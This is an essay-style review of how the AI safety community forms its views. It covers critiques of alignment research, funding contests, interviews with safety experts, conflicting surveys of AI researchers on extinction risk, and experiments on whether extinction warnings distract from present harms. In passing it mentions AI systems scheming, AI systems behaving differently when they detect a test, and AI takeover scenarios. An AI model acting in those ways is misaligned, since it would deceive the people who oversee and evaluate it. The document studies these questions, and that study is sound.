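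Ahmed describes alignment as a sequence of tasks in which researchers elicit human values, encode them in an AI system and test whether it follows them. In this description, the political question of whose values to choose becomes a step in an engineering project. She complains that the goal is too vague for anyone to show that systems have become safer, whereas engineers can test an aeroplane in the setting where people will use it. She accepts that narrow projects such as watermarking a chatbot's text are valuable, but doubts that they need a story about saving the world. Some people who do the work may not believe that story. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed says that computer science professors used Future Fund money to buy time away from teaching and thought of it as just another grant.

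The Future Fund ran a prize competition offering $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved its 15% estimate down to 7% or up to 35%. Entrants had to persuade the fund, so its staff decided what counted as a good argument. The thresholds slightly favoured sceptics over those arguing for greater risk, because going from 15% to 7% divides the odds by 2.3, while going to 35% multiplies them by 3.1.

The fund dissolved within months, after Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt. Open Philanthropy then ran a similar contest and gave one of its two first prizes to an essay arguing that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years. A second prize went to an essay that put the chance of AI systems becoming deceptive by default below 1%. Open Philanthropy also awarded $75,000 to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as the best recent challenge to its own views. A funder that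 wanted only agreement would be unlikely to choose these winners. But the prizes still encouraged people to express disagreement as a forecast, which suits an economist better than someone who thinks forecasts answer the wrong question.

Bloor's rule that the sociology of knowledge applies to sociology too is useful for judging this paper, which appeared in a special issue on AI and power. One of the issue's editors told Hendrix that the contributors had peer-reviewed one another's work. Many of the papers had been hard to publish, and earlier reviewers had objected that some were too negative or generalised too much about a community. AI safety researchers similarly turned to forums partly because established academics dismissed them. A reader who trusts a LessWrong post less because the writer's friends checked it should also trust this paper somewhat less, since its reviewers may have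 been friendly too.

### Seventeen conversations with insiders

In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean reports on 17 interviews he conducted with AI safety experts for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked what human-level AI might look like, how it could cause an existential catastrophe, what might prevent one and what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. He chose people for their variety of opinion, background and seniority, and for being easy to reach. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. None came from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which several interviewees criticised. McLean's counts of how many interviewees held a view are minimums, because he did not raise every topic with everyone.

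Seven respondents accepted, to some degree, the usual story in which an AI system with the wrong goals seizes power, and two rejected it. One of the two, Alex Turner, said that language models usually understand what a user wants, and that a takeover was more likely to happen because a person ordered it. Nora Belrose gave a takeover about a 1% chance and worried more about extreme and permanent inequality, at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics, feared something like a bank run, in which people stop trusting banks and courts that depend on AI systems unable to follow society's rules.

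Hadfield also thought many AI safety researchers were wrong to look for a fixed list of "human values", because norms arise from people's interactions and keep changing. This view is close to the STS criticism of alignment, although McLean counted Hadfield as an AI safety expert.

The respondents bluntly criticized their own movement. Nine said it relied too much on abstract argument, and eight thought the field was too insular. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although concern about safety had played some part in founding all three. Four said that too many people adopted the opinions of a few leaders. Ahmed had complained that prominent figures in the field never have to discuss what we stand to lose if they are wrong. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR AI, came fairly close to discussing this when he told McLean that the community "quite possibly has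 been harmful for the world".

This dissent is evidence against the view that the community has uniform beliefs. It is weaker evidence against a shared culture, because people who share methods can still reach different conclusions, just as physicists who agree on how to read a detector can disagree about what it has found. Belrose, for example, doubted the usual account but expressed her doubts as percentages, as a forecaster would.

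The complaint about abstract argument is a bigger problem for Ahmed and colleagues' account, because it is a dispute about what counts as evidence, which an epistemic culture is supposed to settle. Evan Hubinger defended the older, theoretical style by saying that there had once been no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He told McLean that the best work was now all empirical, which suggests that the culture was changing while Ahmed and colleagues were describing it.

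The interviews cannot show how common dissent is. McLean deliberately looked for varied opinions, which would make dissent seem more common than it is. But a reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?*, objected that the 17 interviewees were intellectually and culturally close to Open Philanthropy. If so, people further from that funder may disagree even more.

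### What researchers say when others ask

Employees of AI companies may not feel free to talk, and later interviewers have handled this problem differently. McLean named many of his respondents. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with research scientists at leading AI companies and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. The interviewees were anonymous by default and could review their quotations before publication.

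The journalist Jasmine Sun went further and joined Silicon Valley's AI circles, where she attended parties and conferences and talked to people off the record. In an interview with Qureshi, she describes a man who thought superintelligent AI systems deserved the future more than people do. Sun does not think most people in the AI companies believe this. Her method may bring out opinions that people would not share with a researcher who asked them to sign a consent form, but readers cannot check how she chose her examples.

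Only about 1% of AI safety papers study people, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026). *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) comes closest to explaining why. It asked experts in AI safety and ethics whether research on human participants suits their field. Several valued such research, and one admitted that "we have such little evidence on the effects on people". Another explained that safety researchers try to get ahead of harms that have not yet happened. This is a reasonable explanation for part of the gap, since researchers cannot interview people about a catastrophe that has not occurred. But they could already study how often a tired operator approves an AI system's bad advice, and the answer would matter to anyone estimating whether people will keep control.

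### Does it matter that the community is close-knit?

Other young sciences have also been close-knit. In the 1940s, the early molecular biologists around Max Delbrück agreed to work on the same seven viruses, which made their results easy to compare. From 1945 they trained newcomers in a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, and the group helped to found modern genetics. Knorr Cetina describes CERN's physicists as living in a closed universe too. But biologists outside Delbrück's group could grow the same viruses, and CERN had two large detectors at the same collider, run by separate teams that could check each other's discoveries. AI safety researchers have no comparable way to check their predictions about events in 2070.

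Defenders of AI safety can also reply, correctly, that the way a belief spread does not settle whether it is true. It does affect how much evidence an expert consensus provides. Suppose that *n* experts estimate a quantity, that their errors are typically the same size, and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *ρ*. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone makes the same mistake. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of this many unrelated ones:

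*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the judgments of 17 experts have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 1.9 independent judgments (17 ÷ 9). The judgments of people who read the same books and defer to the same leaders could be this strongly correlated. Nobody knows the true correlation, and the calculation does not show whether the group's average is too high or too low. Whatever one's values, correlation is a reason to give the experts' agreement less weight and to examine their arguments more closely.

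Experiments can suffer from a shared bias too. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, discusses a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts some 50 years ago to teach apes language. The paper warns that a small group who already fear rogue AI may read too much into a model's behaviour, as the ape researchers did with their animals. The ape research was corrected partly by Herbert Terrace, who had led one of the projects. He reviewed the video recordings and found that his chimpanzee had mostly been copying its teachers' signs. Terrace could change his mind because the recordings existed, and an outsider could have used them in the same way.

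### Working outside the universities

AI safety researchers have practical reasons for avoiding journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay he likened to three years in other fields. Computer science reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them use ChatGPT to do their reviews that a major conference has publicly condemned the practice. Posts on LessWrong often get detailed comments within days. Non-profit organisations can also pay more than a doctoral stipend and give researchers more freedom than companies do. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers mainly for how they would look.

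AI safety groups that are independent of companies have often depended on a few donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Ahmed says that such disclosure is far from universal, and that she and her colleagues found forum users advising one another not to mention links to effective altruism. Many researchers and funders in the Bay Area also live together, date each other and share offices. Academics have close personal ties too, but university departments seldom get so much of their money from one source.

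Transformer reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, keep reinventing existing methods because they do not take part in the older field's conferences. Reviewers from that field could have pointed out the existing methods. A forum that admits people mainly on its members' recommendation cannot easily supply such reviewers. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, requires "significant trust" from existing members and does not consider a professional job in alignment sufficient for admission.

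The field does submit some of its work to peer review. *Whose Safety?* counted 2,182 safety papers at academic venues between 2020 and 2025. But hardly any concerned the catastrophic risks that the field warns the public about, so its claims about those risks, which most need outside scrutiny, seem to receive the least.

### A code for safety research

One proposed remedy would add checks without giving up speed. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out a code of eight principles, with a scoring system that journals, funders and laboratories could use. Keivan Navaie, of Lancaster University, starts from two differences between safety research and ordinary AI research. Safety papers have to show that nobody can make a system do certain things, whereas ordinary papers show what a system can do. They also have to deal with the worst case, while average performance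 is enough for an ordinary paper. A model that behaves well in 99.9% of tests may still be unacceptable because of the other 0.1%.

The code would therefore call for independent verification and a structured statement of the remaining uncertainty. Because some findings are dangerous to publish or commercially secret, the code has four levels of disclosure. Navaie's aim is more like that of the physicists' limits, which state how far a search went as well as what it failed to find. He does not claim that a paper which follows the code proves a system safe. AI safety has an extra difficulty because an AI model, unlike a quark, may behave differently when it detects a test.

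Navaie tried part of his approach on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its main claim. When a sample of *n* papers contains no examples, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that Navaie uses is:

*z*² ÷ (*n* + *z*²), where *z* = 1.96

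For ten papers this is 3.84 ÷ 13.84, or about 28%. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research. This is plausible, but he coded the papers alone, and replications usually come after publication, so new papers in any field can rarely cite one. To show that safety research is worse, he would need to follow the papers for several years and do the same for ordinary AI papers. A larger study with a second coder is under way.

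Insiders want similar changes. *What just happened?*, a post by someone familiar with the alignment field, sets out steps for learning from the field's mistakes. The first is to acknowledge that people no longer share a definition of alignment research under which it is reliably good for the world. The second is to adopt more defensible norms and ways to hold researchers accountable.

A code like Navaie's could correct some of the faults that Ahmed and McLean's respondents describe, such as undisclosed uncertainty and claims that nobody outside the group has checked. Longtermists have as much reason as critics to want these corrections. The code would do less about Ahmed's objection to the choice of problems. Even if two laboratories independently confirmed that a model follows a list of human values, Hadfield would still say that no such list exists.

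## What surveys of AI researchers show

Most AI researchers do not belong to the AI safety community, so interviews with its members reveal little about the wider profession's views. Two large surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In one, conducted in October 2023, the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. In the other, about eight months later, existential risk was the greatest worry about AI in only about 3% of answers.

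### Two surveys, eight months apart

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, led by Katja Grace, ran the earlier survey from 5 to 24 October 2023. It emailed about 20,000 people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and it paid those who responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 people took part. Nearly all of them estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", each answering one of three versions of the question.

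The Department of Science and Technology Studies at University College London (UCL) ran the later survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report that they invited 99,516 randomly chosen authors of AI papers in an online preprint archive, offered no payment, and kept 4,260 responses. They asked for opinions about AI rather than forecasts. They received 3,718 typed answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted them by hand into about 50 categories.

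| | Grace and colleagues | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | 5–24 October 2023 | 20 June–22 July 2024 |
| **Invited** | About 20,000 authors from six publication venues | 99,516 authors of preprints |
| **Responses** | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| **Question** | How likely is AI to cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | What one thing worries you most? |
| **Result** | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | Existential risk in 3.4% of 3,718 answers |

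### How both results can be true

The two surveys' results are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. AI Impacts asked how likely extinction was, while the UCL team asked which danger worried researchers most. If every AI researcher gave extinction a 5% chance and 97% of them worried more about something else, both surveys would get roughly the results they did.

When 1,345 respondents to the AI Impacts survey rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh. Misinformation was also near the top of the UCL survey's list, with 8.8% of answers, behind malicious use (10.6%) and misuse (9.9%). Both groups were fairly optimistic overall. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from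 highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones, and 87% of the UCL respondents thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

A 5% chance of killing all eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives. Anyone ranking worries by expected deaths would be unlikely to put fake news above that. The researchers must have ranked their worries in some other way, perhaps by how soon the harm would come, or else they did not take their own 5% very seriously. We can't tell which from the UCL answers. The UCL team did not ask about probability, so forecasters have little reason to change their estimates of the probability of extinction because few researchers named it first. The finding does correct the impression, easily gained from the news, that most AI researchers worry mainly about extinction. But O'Donovan and colleagues also recommend that policymakers work on present risks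 "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Bareis and colleagues gave similar advice, and a list of worries cannot justify it any better than a literature review could.

The 3.4% also depends on how the coders categorized answers. They had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%), and the AI Impacts question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The coders could give one answer up to three codes, and the percentages in their full table add up to about 137%, so an answer about losing control of a machine that then kills everyone might count twice. The share of answers with at least one of the four codes is therefore between 4.0%, if the codes overlap completely, and 10.4%, if they do not overlap at all. Some of those answers are not about catastrophe, such as the team's example for "advanced AI": "I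 think the most interesting one is AGI."

Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment. The categories also describe causes more than the size of the harm, so a researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus that kills everybody could easily be counted under "malicious use". Even so, no reasonable recoding of these answers would make extinction the main worry of most AI researchers.

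### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts divided its respondents at random among three wordings of the extinction question, which makes it possible to measure what the wording did.

| What might cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
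| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, because the first is one case of the second. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. Perhaps people find a disaster easier to believe in once someone has named a cause. The difference in answers was smaller than the doubling suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share who give at least 10% passes one half. That share was only four percentage points higher for the question about losing control.

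Wording affected the dates much more. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116, although an occupation is presumably made up of tasks. On the question about tasks, respondents who were given a probability and asked for a number of years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who were given the years and asked for a probability put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues say that such effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts.

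An earlier survey, from 2022, did not ask for numerical probabilities. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of 327 computational linguistics researchers agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. "Plausible" is vague, and Carlsmith preferred percentages to avoid this kind of vagueness.

The choice of respondents can matter even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which organisers at Harvard put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to the audience at a public event on the subject. The median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, the organisers had offered bands instead of a blank space and added a remark about AI development being "unimpeded",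 and AI had advanced for more than two years since the original survey. Nobody can tell how much each of these contributed to the gap.

### Objections to the AI Impacts survey

O'Donovan and colleagues think the framing of the AI Impacts survey undermines the value of its findings. They say AI Impacts treated researchers as people with privileged access to the future. In their view, asking for a probability hides how diverse and uncertain researchers' opinions are, and leaves no room for other ways of describing the risk. Stirling's question about whether such a probability means anything applies to these estimates as much as to Carlsmith's.

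The complaint about diversity is fair when applied to headlines that gave only the median, but less fair when applied to the survey, because Grace and colleagues published the spread of answers. Sixty-four percent of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Nearly half of those who expected good outcomes on balance gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones. The complaint about framing is stronger, because respondents who think a question is badly posed cannot express that with a percentage.

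Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts survey's questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had not recruited from the two main conferences on AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later used the same two conferences to represent that field.

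Grace replied to such critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, so few sceptics could have given up halfway. Funders who worry about existential risk paid for the survey, but much of their money went to respondents, to attract people who would otherwise not have taken part. And a person who meant one in a million would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%. Grace accepts that experts' predictions are unreliable, and that it is unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind, since some described other disasters in their comments.

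Her best argument for asking researchers at all is that people used to say nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey shows this is false. That argument holds even if the 5% figure is inaccurate, because thousands of researchers, asked directly, did not dismiss the possibility.

### Who did not answer?

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part. A reader who commented below Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that unconcerned researchers had been less likely to open the survey. Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let *s* be the share of respondents who are worried, and suppose that worried people are *r* times as likely to respond as everyone else. The share of worried people among all those invited is then:

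(*s* ÷ *r*) ÷ (*s* ÷ *r* + 1 − *s*)

When the question was worded most plainly, 47% of respondents gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance. If people with this view were three times as likely to respond as others, the true share would be 23%, still a large minority.

The median is more sensitive to who responds. On a more general question, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance. If researchers with that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as others, the true share would be slightly under half, which would put the median below 5%.

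Grace points out that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. It seems unlikely that a strong interest in extinction made them take part, so a large bias is improbable, although a person can be uneasy about AI without having thought about it much.

The UCL survey has the same weakness to a greater degree. O'Donovan and colleagues put the survey's response rate at 7.6%, counting the 7,595 people who started it, whereas AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Both figures are right, because only 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited, entered the analysis. Even the higher figure is about half the response rate of the AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer, but they do not report comparing respondents with non-respondents,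 as AI Impacts did for gender and some other characteristics. However, their main finding could hold even with considerable bias. If researchers who worry most about extinction were only half as likely to answer as their colleagues, their true share would be 6.6% instead of 3.4%.

### Do unworried researchers know less about AI safety?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree about catastrophe. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded.

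Participants rated how well they knew various terms, including "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the argument that machines with different goals would seek the same means. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew it better were less inclined to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Similarly, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

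A correlation of −0.23 is weak. Its square is about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for around 5% of the variation in opinion. If all 111 people answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05, which includes values too small to matter.

The correlation also doesn't show that familiarity causes concern, because people who are already alarmed may read more of the literature. The sample also included about ten AI safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship that funded Field's own work. They know the vocabulary from their jobs, and many presumably chose those jobs because they were worried. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. Such a distinctive group, though small, could produce much of the correlation even if familiarity had no effect on anyone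 else.

Field also ran an experiment, which is a better test of causation. Participants read one of four randomly assigned texts, including an explanation of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the readings had any effect. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, because only 87 people continued past this stage and reading a short passage is a poor substitute for knowing a subject. The result still does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the argument to them.

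STS scholars call this kind of explanation the "deficit model", the idea that people distrust a technology, or experts' opinions of it, because they lack knowledge. O'Donovan and colleagues think social research has discredited it. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the UCL survey, found that AI researchers tend to apply it to the public. Field applies it to AI researchers. But Field's most worried participants were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same data to argue that people fear AI because they do not understand how it works. Under Bloor's symmetry principle, a sociologist who used ignorance to explain one side's opinion would have to consider whether it also explains the other side's.

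### Are the people closest to AI less certain?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a different relation between knowledge and doubt, the certainty trough, based on his research on nuclear missile guidance systems. The engineers who designed and tested the systems knew how much could go wrong and had many doubts about the missiles' accuracy. People one step removed, who were committed to the missiles but relied on other people's results, were much more confident. Outsiders who opposed the programme or favoured a rival weapon were also doubtful. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore dips in the middle.

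O'Donovan and colleagues cite MacKenzie and conclude that their results support the related hypothesis that "distance lends enchantment". They write that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain. Their survey cannot establish this, though it may well be true.

The survey did not measure uncertainty. It found that researchers worry about many different things, but people can disagree widely while each is entirely sure of their own view. On one of the few questions about the future, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, which is not an obvious sign of doubt, while 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither.

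The UCL team also lacked the comparison group needed to test the certainty trough, which predicts that confidence will be highest among people who promote AI without building it, such as investors, product managers and officials. The team did not survey any of these as distinct groups. It compared researchers with the British public, who are even further from the work, and the results do not suggest that distance makes people more enthusiastic or more certain about AI. In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 57% of the public thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, compared with 87% of the researchers. The public was also more likely to think AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives (36%, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers). On whether companies should need permission to train AI on people's work, 25% of the public and 5% of researchers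 said they didn't know, so the researchers were less uncertain if "don't know" is a measure of uncertainty.

The UCL team could run a rough test with its existing data by checking whether the respondents most involved with AI chose the neutral answers more often. Respondents reported how far their jobs involved AI, and 75% said "mostly", 20% "somewhat" and 4.7% "slightly". A proper test would put the same questions to engineers who train the largest models, to the executives and investors who depend on them, to regulators and to critics. It would ask each person for a range as well as a best guess, because a wider range indicates more uncertainty. The results might be uncomfortable for both sides, since a forum writer who is sure that AI will kill us and a sociologist who is sure that it won't are both some distance from the technology.

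### Newer surveys

Both large surveys are now more than two years old, and researchers' expectations can shift quickly. In 2022, AI Impacts respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In 2023, that date moved to 2047. But the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Either opinions about the danger are very stable, or people write 5% to mean "unlikely, but not negligible".

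AI Impacts has since published its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own 2023 survey and the UCL survey were both larger.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of the risks were each more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. This is less alarming than it sounds next to the AI Impacts result, because the examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A large cyberattack could qualify without bringing humanity near extinction. The five risks that the experts expected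 to do the most severe harm included false information and the centralisation of power, as well as the dangerous capabilities and weapons that AI safety researchers emphasise. A survey that makes people choose one greatest worry would miss this combination.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. Opinion may have shifted a long way since 2023, but the AI Impacts survey did not offer stopping as an answer, so comparing the two surveys cannot show how far.

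## Experiments on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Many critics of AI safety believe that warnings of extinction distract from the harm AI is already doing. Jack Stilgoe, an STS scholar at University College London, discussed this complaint in *Science* in 2024. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) cites him for the phrase that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room".

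The June 2023 *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* had already argued that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objected that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* is largely a criticism of the editorial, and quotes it as comparing the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand".

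### Public concern, money and lawmakers' time

To say that extinction warnings distract people is to compare the actual world with one that has fewer warnings, and to claim that present harms would get more attention there. "Attention" can mean at least three things:

- **Public concern.** People who read about extinction may worry less about biased hiring software or faked photographs.
- **Research money.** Foundations, companies and governments may pay for work on future systems with money they would have spent on present harms. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list academics and funders, along with regulators, among the people whom critics believe the warnings have distracted.
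- **Lawmakers' time.** A parliament may hold its one AI debate of the year on extinction. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords said that exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

Any of these can happen without the others. For example, voters could stay just as worried about biased software while all the new research money went to other problems.

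The word "distract" also contains a judgement about the risk, since people wouldn't call it a distraction to move money from a small danger to a large one. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, has called existential risk from AI a "ghost story". Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says his sympathies lie mostly with AI safety, agrees that if she is right, there is a strong case for spending the resources on something else. An experiment can show whether attention moves, but deciding whether it should move also requires an estimate of the risk and a view of how much future lives matter.

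### Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments

The best evidence on public concern comes from three online experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports the results, which cover 10,800 people. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

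Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four main groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

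Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it, a question they call "capability". They realised that this might mix up an outcome's probability with its importance, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three questions.

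The extinction headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right about public concern, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows the results for those ratings. The adjusted *P* value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

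| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | **−0.42** | 0.051 |
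| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one of those is statistically convincing. The other change, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. A contrast with extinction might produce such a fall, since a biased algorithm could seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

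The fall did not recur in the third experiment. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. But half the participants in the second experiment were British, while everyone in the third was American. The article does not report the British and American results separately, so the warnings may have had a contrast effect in Britain that the third experiment could not detect. Repeating the experiment in Britain would test this.

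Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read. But they rated the impact of the two about the same. It seems unlikely that they thought human extinction would matter no more than biased algorithms or lost jobs. They may have given high ratings to anything that sounded bad, in which case a ten-point scale is poorly suited to detecting a change in priorities.

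### What a rating leaves out

The experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make Americans much less concerned about AI's present harms, at least in the few minutes afterward. They are weaker evidence about what people think of unprompted. Someone absorbed in a story about extinction might forget about biased software for a week, but a survey question about biased software would immediately remind them.

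Hoes and Gilardi's comparison with a control group also differs from the choice a newspaper editor makes. An editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about faked photographs, but the control group read no story at all. Comparing the people who read about extinction with those who read about immediate harms would be closer to the editor's choice. Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so other researchers could make this comparison.

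Hoes was fairly cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Some readers went further. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treats the result as a refutation of the common claim that existential risk distracts from immediate harms. The result refutes, at most, the version of that claim about public concern, since none of the participants were responsible for allocating research budgets or scheduling legislation.

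### Smaller tests

The other direct experiment had only 82 participants, who were students according to BlueDot's *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*. Friedrich ran it as a project for an AI safety course and describes it in the post *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI*. Some participants answered questions about AI safety first, and others started with AI bias. Those who started with safety did not think bias less important and were no less willing to support research on it. They were somewhat more in favour of policies against it.

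This agrees with Hoes and Gilardi but adds little evidence, because the groups were small. If they were equal in size, each had about 41 people, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Friedrich also found that students who worried about one danger tended to worry about the other, with a correlation of 0.28. That would be surprising if each person had a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two dangers.

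Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst, and those about jobs and children did best. They conclude that campaigns built around extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. If so, the warnings are unlikely to have captured the public's concern, but they could still use up money that organisations could have spent on more effective advertisements, such as ones about jobs.

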